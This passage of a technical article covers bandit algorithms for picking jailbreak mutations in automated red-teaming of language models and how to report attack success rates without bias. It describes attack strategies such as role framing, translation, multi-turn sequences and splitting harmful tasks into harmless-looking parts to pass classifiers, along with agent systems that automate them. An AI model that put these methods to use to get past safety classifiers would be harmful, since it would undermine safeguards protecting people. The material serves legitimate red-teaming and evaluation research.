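$$\ln \frac{1 + \text{successes}}{1 + \text{failures}}$$

An attack that has failed 19 times without a success loses only three points, or about three places, and one that has succeeded 60 times without a failure gains about four. If the selector ranks the best attack tenth, feedback within 100 requests cannot bring it to the top. The small effect of feedback also explains why the rule's results depended little on the order of the requests. Over five orders, its Success@5 varied by at most 2 percentage points in each condition, while Thompson sampling's varied by 2 to 8.

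That variation is large compared with the gains from feedback. With SmoothLLM, which checks whether an attack survives small changes to the prompt, Thompson sampling's average Success@5 was 3.8 points above the static ranking's, but its results varied by up to 8 points depending on the order. A tester who runs an adaptive rule once can't tell whether a gain of this size came from the rule or from a lucky order.

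### Giving LinUCB a history

LinUCB was not among the rules in the study, but it can use old results in a similar way. Its knowledge of a mutation consists of A and b, so the program can fill them before the run:

$$A = I + w\sum_s x_s x_s^\top, \qquad b = w \sum_s r_s x_s$$

The sums run over the old attempts, and w is between 0 and 1. With w = 1, an old attempt counts as much as a new one. With w = 0.1, ten old attempts count as one new attempt, which matches the Thompson sampling settings above.

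Suppose a mutation succeeded in 30 of 50 old attempts, a new defense now stops it completely, and another mutation consistently succeeds 20% of the time. With a constant as the only feature and no exploration bonus, the first mutation must fail 100 times before the program ranks the second one higher if old attempts keep their full weight (w = 1), but only 10 times if they count a tenth as much (w = 0.1).

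*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) proves an error bound for estimates that count some past results more than others. The bound assumes that the true weights are the same in the old and new data. If a new defense has changed them, the old results bias the predictions. The bonus does not account for this bias, but a small w limits it.

Unlike success counts, a matrix A filled in from old attempts records which kinds of request those attempts covered. If every old request was technical, the exploration bonus stays large for other requests. But LinUCB's confidence intervals will be narrowest for technical requests, even if the defense has since changed the results for them.

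Sometimes a tester has only the old weights, $\theta_0$, and not the log. Setting $A = cI$ and $b = c\,\theta_0$ makes the first predictions equal to the old ones. The larger $c$ is, the more new evidence it takes to change them. Because $A$ is then the same in all directions, it does not record which kinds of request the old weights were based on.

Old results can come from the tester's own runs or from published ones, as Shukla and colleagues suggest. The features and verdicts must have the same meaning and scale in both runs. If the old judge was more lenient towards some mutations than the new one, LinUCB will start with a bias towards them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* did much better than random combination on a target it had not trained on, which is some evidence that results transfer between targets.

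Anthropic uses a history of this kind to compare versions of a defense. Its library has 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that worked before. 智东西 reports that starting from this library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours without changing the ranking of the versions.

### A target that changes during the run

LinUCB adapts slowly when a developer updates the target or its filters during the run. If a mutation succeeded in 300 of 500 attempts before the update and then stops working, LinUCB still predicts a success rate of about 50% after 100 failures in a row.

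Russac and colleagues propose D-LinUCB, which gradually forgets. In every round the program multiplies its past data by a *discount* γ slightly below 1 before adding the new result:

$$A \leftarrow \gamma A + x x^\top + (1-\gamma)\lambda I, \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + r x$$

The last term in the update of A keeps the ridge penalty at its original strength λ, which would otherwise fade with the data. D-LinUCB also keeps a second matrix, $\tilde A$, which it discounts by γ², and computes the bonus from

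$$\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} \tilde A\, A^{-1} x}$$

It needs both matrices because multiplying a result by a factor multiplies the variance of its noise by the square of that factor.

With γ = 0.95, the weights of all past attempts add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the program's estimates rest on the equivalent of about 20 full-weight attempts. A result loses half its weight after 14 rounds and 95% after about 60.

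A memory of 20 attempts is far too short for a pool of 70 mutations with separate weights. In each round, the program discounts the data for every mutation, including those it didn't use, so it retains on average less than a third of an attempt per mutation. Retaining ten attempts per mutation requires a memory of 700 attempts, or γ ≈ 0.9986, but the program then takes several hundred attempts to adjust to an update to the target model. Even with that longer memory, if 1% of attempts succeed, the program retains only about seven successes for the whole pool. Sharing weights between mutations would help, because each result would then inform the predictions for many mutations.

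Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu proposed a version with a *sliding window*, which uses only the most recent attempts and drops everything older. The program has to store the attempts in the window so that it can remove them later, whereas D-LinUCB stores only its matrices and b. If $B_T$ is the total distance that the true weights move during the run, both methods have regret bounds of the order of

$$(dT)^{2/3}\, B_T^{1/3}$$

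Regret here compares the program with the best choice in each round, even if that choice changes.

The best memory length depends on how much the target changes, $B_T$. For D-LinUCB, the theoretically recommended memory is $(dT/B_T)^{2/3}$ attempts. With 36 shared features ($d$) and 9,036 attempts ($T$), that is about 4,700 attempts if $B_T$ is 1 and about 1,000 if it is 10. A tester can't know $B_T$ in advance, and *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) calls the need to know it rarely practical.

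Russac and colleagues tested the methods on simulated rewards. In one test with two features and 6,000 rounds, the true weights changed abruptly at rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Ordinary LinUCB was still performing poorly long after the last change, while D-LinUCB and the sliding window adapted to each change after some delay. Both had the advantage of a memory length, about 170 rounds, computed from the true $B_T$. Another method, which starts a new model when it detects a change, detected the first change in 95% of the runs, the second in none and the third in 6%.

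Forgetting old data makes results worse when nothing changes. In a test with 50 features from advertising data, LinUCB did better than the forgetting methods for the first 4,000 rounds because it used all its data. After the researchers reversed the sign of 60% of the weights, the forgetting methods did much better than LinUCB.

In the test with abrupt changes, the best method was an idealized LinUCB that was given the time of each change and restarted. Developers who test their own models often have this information because they know when they deployed an update. They can shrink the old data once, at the time of the update, by the same factor w as in a warm start, instead of discarding it all. An outside tester could resend a few old prompts at regular intervals. If the target normally gives the same response to the same prompt, a different response suggests that something has changed.

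#### EXP3

EXP3 does not assume that a mutation has a fixed success rate. Its guarantee covers any sequence of rewards, even one an opponent fixed before the run to make learning difficult. After each attempt, the program divides the reward by its probability of choosing that mutation. If it had a 5% chance of choosing translation and translation succeeds, the success counts as 20. The program chooses translation in only about one of 20 such rounds, so the estimate is right on average. EXP3 then multiplies the mutation's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with this estimate.

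EXP3's guarantee is limited because it compares the algorithm only with the best single arm over the whole run. Suppose the target is updated halfway through a run, and role framing succeeds 60% of the time before the update and never afterwards, while rewording never succeeds before it and succeeds 60% of the time afterwards. Either mutation alone averages 30%, so a program that averages 30% has no regret by this measure. A program that switched mutations at the update would reach 60%. D-LinUCB's guarantee accounts for such switches, but it assumes a linear model and a known amount of change.

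For 70 mutations and 9,036 attempts, the standard bound for EXP3 is about 4,300 lost successes. Random choice from the jailbreak pool would lose fewer, roughly 3,500, so here too the bound is of little use for a run of this length. EXP3 scored slightly higher than LinUCB in the comparison by Shukla and colleagues, but the targets there didn't change, so the comparison didn't test how well either rule adapts. In their transfer setting, learning stops before the test, so no rule could have adapted to a change during it.

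### When a mutated prompt becomes the next seed

If a mutated prompt becomes the seed for the next mutation, each choice of mutation affects later contexts, and LinUCB doesn't account for this.

Suppose the program has two attempts per request. On an unmodified request, rewording succeeds 20% of the time and role framing 10%. If rewording fails, the best follow-up also succeeds 20% of the time. If role framing fails, translating the role-framed prompt succeeds 60% of the time.

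| First mutation | Success on first attempt | Success on second attempt if the first fails | Success@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Role framing | 10% | 60% | 64% |

LinUCB can learn all four success rates if the context records which mutations the prompt has been through. It will still start with rewording, because 20% is more than 10%. Its regret is zero by the usual definition, since it makes the best choice in every context that arises, but it never reaches the contexts in which translation works so well.

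To choose role framing, the program has to plan. It needs an estimate of each mutation's value that includes later rewards, as in Q-learning:

$$Q(x, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x', a') \,\big]$$

Here x′ is the context after mutation a, and γ now determines how much later rewards count. If the attempt succeeds, the program stops working on the request, so the second term is zero. In this example, role framing has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.26. *TurboFuzzLLM* has a look-ahead term but sets γ to 0.1, which would be too low here.

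Planning takes more data because the number of possible histories grows quickly. For example, 70 mutations form 4,830 ordered pairs of different mutations. A tester could add a few promising pairs as arms, so that LinUCB can choose "role framing, then translation" just as it would a single mutation. Applying every mutation to the original request in a new conversation avoids the problem, but rules out combinations that might work.

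The same problem arises when an attack takes several turns of conversation, because the target's answer depends on everything said so far. In *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models*, Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) treat choosing messages that change the conversation's context as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their program learns which sequences of these messages work, and they derive bounds on the expected number of messages before a success. They report an attack success rate of 95% on open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, well above the rates of three earlier attack methods. Those methods use different kinds of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bandit contributed.

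### When successes leave the pool

If a program drops each request after a success, as *TurboFuzzLLM* does, a good mutation appears to get worse because its successes remove the requests it works best on.

Suppose mutation M succeeds 80% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, while mutation N succeeds 30% of the time on all of them. The program can't distinguish the two halves. It starts with 100 requests and applies M to every remaining request in each pass.

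| Pass | Requests left at the start | True success rate of M in this pass | LinUCB's prediction for M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 55 | 23% | 37% |
| 3 | 42.5 | 13% | 32% |
| 4 | 36.9 | 11% | 29% |

N is the better choice from the second pass on. But if LinUCB predicts 30% for N and the bonuses are negligible, it keeps using M until the fourth pass, because M's early successes still count in full.

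Russac and colleagues point to related work on *rotting bandits*, whose arms give smaller rewards the more the program uses them. Here M's successes can also lower the success rates of other mutations that work on the same easy requests. Discounting old results would make the program switch sooner, but it would also discard useful results, because M is as effective on a new request as it ever was.

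A better solution is to add a feature for the number of times M has already failed on the request. M's success rate is 45% on new requests and 23% on those where it has failed once, and these rates stay the same throughout the run. The weights are then constant again if the feature has a separate value for each number of failures. But this feature depends on the program's earlier choices, so the program again needs to plan ahead to get the best total result.

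### Agents that choose and invent attacks

A language model can read the whole history of a test and decide what to try next without a fixed list of features. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, then picks attacks and transformations from a library. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge. The developers chose it because more cautious models sometimes refuse to plan the attacks, a problem that a bandit doesn't have.

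Dreadnode's agent still works from a library, whereas *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the attack programs itself. In each generation, GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs and their success rates and writes several new ones. The program that does best on a small set of requests goes through a full test and is added to the archive. The programs can also use a memory of prompts that failed or succeeded. The resulting programs succeeded on 96% of requests on Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for the strongest earlier method reported for that target. In bandit terms, the set of arms grows with each generation, and the model uses the results of old arms to design new ones.

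Anvil also adapts its attacks to the target's replies. It runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each changes its approach based on the replies it receives. Researchers can give the sessions some strategies to start with. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares Anvil with human testers in a bug bounty, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks or months.

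Anthropic also had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 strategies. 智东西 reports that 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human one and 6 only in Anvil's. A bandit that started with the 48 human strategies as its arms could never have chosen those six. But Anvil missed the 18 that only people found, so being able to invent attacks doesn't guarantee broad coverage.

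In tests of cybersecurity tasks, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find a version of a request that the classifier would accept, for example by rewording or translating it. A bandit such as LinUCB could choose among these rewordings and translations. Anvil also divides a task into smaller ones that look harmless and works through them in turn. The right division depends on the task and the target's earlier replies, so a tester can't list the possible divisions in advance and give each its own weights.

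Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated system, which was also an agent but lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75. Comparing Anvil with a bandit that chooses from the strategies Anvil used would show how much of Anvil's success depends on inventing and adapting attacks.

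An agent could also give LinUCB new mutations during a run. If each mutation has its own weights, a new one starts with no data and a large bonus. Suppose the best existing mutation succeeds 80% of the time and its bonus is negligible. With a constant as the only feature and α = 2.63, a useless new mutation has to fail ten times before LinUCB returns to the best one. If the agent adds a useless mutation every ten attempts, LinUCB will spend the whole run testing them. Shared weights would let the program predict a new mutation's success from its features, but only if those features describe what is new about it.

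## What a success rate from an adaptive run measures

A tester may want many successful attacks, the single best mutation, examples of many different weaknesses, or an estimate of how vulnerable the target is. LinUCB maximizes the number of successes, so its results can mislead a tester who has one of the other goals.

### Different goals need different methods

On the invented target introduced at the start, role framing succeeds 30% of the time, rewording 20% and translation 10%. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (Fan, Tan and Wei, 2025) describes how a UCB rule divides a long run so that every arm ends up with about the same score, which is its success rate plus its bonus. If LinUCB has a constant as its only feature and α = 1, an arm's bonus after n attempts is about 1/√n, and 1,000 attempts divide roughly as follows.

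| Mutation | Success rate | LinUCB's attempts | Standard error | Attempts in an equal split | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role framing | 30% | 925 | 1.5 points | 333 | 2.5 points |
| Rewording | 20% | 57 | 5.3 points | 333 | 2.2 points |
| Translation | 10% | 18 | 7.1 points | 333 | 1.6 points |

LinUCB collects about 291 successes and the equal split about 200. LinUCB is clearly better if the tester needs successful attacks, for instance as training data for a defense.

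LinUCB is worse than an equal split at showing which mutation is best. The measured gap between role framing and rewording has a standard error of 5.5 points with LinUCB's attempts and 3.3 with the equal split, and the true gap is 10 points. *Best-arm identification* methods look for the best arm with as few attempts as possible, or with the smallest chance of error for a fixed budget. They spend their attempts on comparing the leading candidates, whereas LinUCB mostly repeats the leader. A simple version, sequential halving, splits the budget equally over several rounds and drops the worse half of the mutations after each. With 70 mutations and 9,036 attempts, there are seven rounds. Every mutation gets about 18 attempts in the first round, and the two finalists end up with about 1,600 each, which gives the gap between them a standard error of at most 1.8 points.

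*Quality-diversity search* is better than LinUCB for finding many different weaknesses, because LinUCB gets the same reward for repeating a known weakness as for finding a new one. The program divides the possible attacks into cells, such as one for each pairing of harm category and attack style, and keeps the best prompt found so far in each. It mutates these prompts to fill empty cells and improve weak ones. *REPRO* cites Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, as an example of this approach in red-teaming. With ten categories and ten styles, the result of a run is the number of cells, out of 100, that contain a working attack. A tester could keep LinUCB and reward only the first success in each cell, but a mutation's rewards would then fall as the cells filled up, which breaks LinUCB's assumption of fixed weights.

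To estimate vulnerability, the tester should use *fixed sampling*, which means deciding before the run which requests and mutations to combine and in what proportions, then counting the successes. In the invented example, equal proportions give an ASR of 20% and LinUCB gives 29.1%. Suppose the developer improves the target so that rewording succeeds only 5% of the time and translation 1%, while role framing still succeeds 30% of the time. The ASR from fixed sampling drops to 12%, but LinUCB's rises slightly to 29.4% because the program stops trying the two weak mutations sooner. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of ASRs that are not comparable. A comparison of two adaptive runs can easily have this flaw.

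The 20% depends on the mix of mutations the tester chose, so it isn't the target's "true" vulnerability either. A tester worried about a determined attacker might prefer to report the success rate of the best mutation, measured on new requests.

### Why the averages are biased

Even a single mutation's measured success rate is biased if the program chose mutations adaptively. Suppose a mutation succeeds half the time, and the program tries it once, then tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded.

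| Results | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. A success on the first attempt leads to a second attempt, which tends to pull the average down, but after a first failure there is no second attempt to raise the average above zero.

Each attempt still succeeds half the time. Over many such runs, the program makes 1.5 attempts per run and gets 0.75 successes, a ratio of exactly 0.5. The bias appears because a run with one attempt counts as much in the expected average as a run with two. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for an arm with average reward $\hat\mu$ after N attempts:

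$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of attempts is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. The average is too low whenever better records come with more attempts, as they do under most bandit rules.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the bias is never positive for a fixed arm after a fixed number of rounds, if the selection rule meets two conditions. If the rule picks an arm, it must still pick that arm if its average were higher over the same number of attempts. If the rule doesn't pick an arm, that arm's results must not affect which other arm it picks. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB meet both conditions, as does LinUCB with a constant as its only feature. An appendix extends the result to Thompson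 sampling. The theorem doesn't apply directly to LinUCB with more features, but early failures still lower a mutation's predicted success, so it gets fewer attempts that could raise its average.

The downward bias can be larger for weaker arms. In a small example by Nie and colleagues, the program tries two arms once each and gives a third attempt to the one that did better, or to the first arm if they tie. With true success rates of 30% and 20%, their formulas give expected observed rates of 27.9% and 14.4%, which makes the gap between the arms look larger than it is. In their simulations with a UCB rule, the best arm's bias soon vanished, but inferior arms could stay biased for a long time.

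Stopping rules can push the average the other way. Shin and colleagues consider a program that stops at the first success. With a true rate of p, the expected average is

$$\frac{p \ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

which is about 8% if p is 2%. Many red-teaming programs stop work on a request when an attack succeeds. A tester who computes a success rate for each request and averages those rates would then report 8%, while dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 2%. Reporting only the mutation with the best record also biases the result upward, because the best record is partly luck. When a program does all of these things, the total bias can have either sign.

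### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to make two attempts each time, let the program learn from the first, and average only the results of the second. Nie and colleagues show that this average is unbiased, but the method doubles the number of queries. In red-teaming, the second attempt also needs a new request, because a target that always answers the same prompt in the same way would only repeat the first result.

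*Inverse propensity weighting* uses all the data. Let $e_t(a)$ be the probability that the program picks mutation a in round t. The estimate of the mutation's success rate over T rounds is

$$\hat\mu_a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}(a_t = a)}{e_t(a)}\, r_t$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t = a)$ is 1 in rounds where the program picked a and 0 otherwise. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes this weighting as standard for adaptive designs, and EXP3 uses the same division. In the example with two attempts, suppose the program makes the second attempt with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The estimate is then 0.5 on average, as it should be. But a success after an initial failure counts as ten, so in that case the estimated success rate is 500%.

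Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, reduce this variability in two steps. They start from a known improvement on the formula, which adds a prediction $\hat m_t(a)$ based only on earlier rounds. The score for each round is

$$\hat m_t(a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(a_t = a)}{e_t(a)}\big(r_t - \hat m_t(a)\big)$$

and its average remains unbiased even if the prediction is poor. LinUCB's own prediction could fill this role, and a wrong linear model would then make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

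One method gives less weight to rounds in which the mutation had a small chance of selection. In the simplest version, the weight is proportional to the square root of that chance. A result from a round with a 1% chance then counts about 10 times as much as one from a round where the choice was certain, instead of the 100 times it would count with inverse-probability weighting alone. The weights introduce a small bias that disappears in long runs, but the estimate divided by its estimated standard error approaches a normal distribution, so the tester can compute ordinary confidence intervals.

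Hadad and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of Thompson sampling with three arms and up to 100,000 rounds. The method's intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the plain average missed it far too often when the arms were equal or nearly equal. Yet the plain average was often closer to the truth than the corrected estimate, particularly when one arm was clearly better. A tester who only wants to estimate a mutation's success rate may not need the correction, which matters more for a claim that one mutation beats another.

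### LinUCB needs some random choices

These weights require every mutation to have a known chance above zero in every round. LinUCB doesn't meet this condition because, given the request and past results, it always picks the mutation with the highest score, so that mutation has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. With these probabilities, the formula returns a mutation's successes divided by all rounds. In the opening example, translation has about 1.8 expected successes in 1,000 rounds, so the estimate would be 0.2% instead of 10%. LinUCB can pick different mutations for different requests, but it then uses each mutation mainly on requests where it predicts that mutation will do well.

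Picking mutations at random in a small share of rounds solves the problem. Suppose the program follows LinUCB in 90% of rounds and picks uniformly from all 70 mutations in the other 10%. The mutation LinUCB selects then has a probability of about 0.901, and every other mutation has a probability of 1/700. If the program logs these probabilities, the tester can apply the weights. Hadad and colleagues allow the probabilities to shrink during the run, as long as they don't do so too fast, so a constant 10% share is more than enough.

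In a run of 9,036 attempts, this gives about 904 random picks, or 13 per mutation. For a mutation that LinUCB never favors, the estimate depends on those 13 attempts, and at a success rate of 30% its standard error is about 13 percentage points. Pooling the random picks gives a much more useful estimate, the target's ASR under uniform choice, which has a standard error of at most 1.7 points and doesn't depend on how well LinUCB learned. In the jailbreak pool, where a random pick scored about 39 points below the best technique, the random share would reduce the number of successes by at most about 350. The same attempts can also be used for the linearity checks described earlier.

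If the run is already over and contains no random picks, the tester has fewer options. Hadad and colleagues mention one, *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that hold at every point of a run at once. These intervals work with deterministic rules such as UCB and need only a known range for the rewards, such as 0 to 1, but they are often wide.

Recent theory gives narrower intervals for LinUCB under strong assumptions. Fan and colleagues prove that the errors in LinUCB's estimated weights approach a normal distribution without any reweighting. Their proof requires an exactly linear reward and lets the program choose any point in a ball of features, whereas a red-teamer has a fixed list of mutations. The error also shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many attempts, compared with four times in an ordinary sample. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive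 Experiments* (Shen, Zenati and colleagues, 2026) requires LinUCB's sampling to stabilize only in the direction that matters for the quantity being estimated. It also assumes a linear reward and noise with the same variance everywhere. A 0-or-1 reward violates the equal-variance assumption, since its variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.09 at 10%.

### How the attempt budget changes the headline

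Many headline figures are the share of requests with at least one successful attempt. This share rises with the number of attempts even if the program learns nothing. The table shows it for three per-attempt success rates, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 24 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 78% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 38% | 95% |
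| 4% | 4% | 18% | 62% | 99.8% |

A target that resists 98% of attempts thus has a headline attack success rate of about 95% with 150 attempts per request, the budget that *Adaptive Instruction Composition* allowed on HarmBench. That rate is roughly right for an attacker who can retry freely. If a service blocks users after a few refusals, the lower rates on the left of the table are more realistic.

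Independence is a strong assumption here. If attempts succeed 20% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, the average per attempt is still 2%, but 150 attempts per request succeed on only 10% of requests. The tester therefore can't work out one figure from the other and has to measure both.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* also reports the average number of attempts per request, counting a failed request as the full budget of five. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the static ranking reached a 99% success rate within five attempts and needed 1.14 attempts on average, so retries contributed little to the high rate. The average is less informative for hard targets, because a request that would have taken 500 attempts also counts as five.

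### REPRO and the 100% success rate

*REPRO* reports success on every request for all 36 targets it tested, which include GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1. The program maintains 24 prompts for each request. In each iteration, it keeps the best few, mutates and combines them, and sends the new prompts to the target. To choose a mutation strategy, it scores each one by adding its past success rate, its match with an analysis of the latest failures, and an exploration bonus like UCB1's. It then picks at random, favoring strategies with high scores. The researchers call this hybrid Thompson sampling, although it uses the mean of each Beta distribution instead of a random draw.

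The researchers had kept query logs for 211 requests on five targets. The median was 24 queries per request, which is the size of the initial population, so more than half of the requests ended before the bandit had chosen a strategy. Up to eight of the initial prompts could be based on attacks that had worked on earlier requests, so the median partly reflects work done before the count began. The mean was 161 queries and the maximum was 5,589.

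The researchers give two caveats about the 100% success rate. The same judge guides the search and produces the final score, and the search stops as soon as this judge accepts a response. A wrong acceptance therefore counts as a success, and the program never revisits it. Over thousands of attempts, even a judge with a low false-positive rate would probably accept at least one failed attack.

To check for leniency, the researchers had two other models judge 365 responses from five of the targets. They conclude that the search judge was the strictest, but their table of disagreements shows the opposite. As the table is labeled, the search judge accepted 237 responses, while GPT-4 rejected 54 of those and accepted 189 overall. The labels are probably right, because the researchers aimed for a sample with 70% accepted responses. The sample doesn't give the error rate of the final scores, but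 it removes their main argument that the 100% success rate is not inflated. They also rescored successful attacks with the instructions from two benchmarks and again got 100%, but they didn't use the benchmarks' own judges.

#### What the ablation says about the bandit

The researchers tested the strategy selector by replacing it with uniform random choice. They used 50 requests, up to 100 iterations per request and no attacks saved from earlier runs.

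| Version | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 100% | 98% |
| Uniform choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No combining of prompts | 90% | 90% |
| No failure analysis | 100% | 94% |

The selector appears to help by 12 points on one target and 8 on the other, but these are differences of six and four requests in a single run per version. Even if all six differences favor the full program, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, above the threshold of 0.0125 after correcting for four comparisons. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 93 to 140 requests. They also found no real difference in how quickly the versions succeeded. Because uniform choice removes all three parts of the selector at once, the test can't show how much of the gain came from learning which strategies succeed.

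Uniform choice solved 88% of the requests on GPT-4o mini, so no selector could have added more than 12 percentage points. The main experiment had no 100-iteration limit, so uniform choice would probably have come even closer to 100% there.

The table of budgets shows how such a ceiling hides a selector's contribution. Suppose a selector doubles the success rate per attempt from 2% to 4%. With 150 attempts, the share of requests solved rises by less than 5 points, from 95% to 99.8%. With 24 attempts it rises by 24 points, and the difference peaks at about 25 points with 34 attempts. With no limit on attempts, the average number needed for a success falls from 50 to 25, which reflects the full doubling. A comparison of selectors should therefore use budgets at which neither success rate is close to 0% or 100%, or show the success rate at every budget.

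### What to report

Readers need at least five pieces of information to interpret a result from an adaptive run.

1. The budget. This means the maximum number of attempts per request and in total, including any used for tuning or for collecting old results. *REPRO*'s library of strategies grew from 37 to 58 across runs, so targets tested later had an advantage that their query counts don't show. Success rates at several budgets are more informative than one.

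2. The stopping rule. Readers should know whether the program stops at the first success, how the tester counts requests that never succeed, and whether anyone decided to end or extend the run after seeing results.

3. The judge used for the search and the judge used for the final score. If they are the same, the tester should have people or an independent judge check a random sample of the accepted responses. *REPRO*'s researchers call a check by an independent judge the most valuable addition to their own evaluation.

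4. The selection log. For every attempt, it should record the request, the features, the mutation, the probability of choosing it and the verdict, in order. *REPRO* ranks strategies for each model family by their number of successes, which partly reflects how often the program chose them. The researchers didn't keep the raw counts for each strategy, so readers can't correct for this.

5. A baseline that chooses uniformly at equal cost. It should use the same mutations, requests, judge and stopping rule, and both versions should run several times with different random seeds and request orders. *REPRO* takes its comparison figures from other papers, including one for a method designed for about 20 queries per request, while its own program could use thousands. Equal cost should also cover the selector's own expenses. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* counts the text that its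 selector model processes separately from the cost of the attacks, which lets a tester work out how many extra random attempts the same money would have bought.
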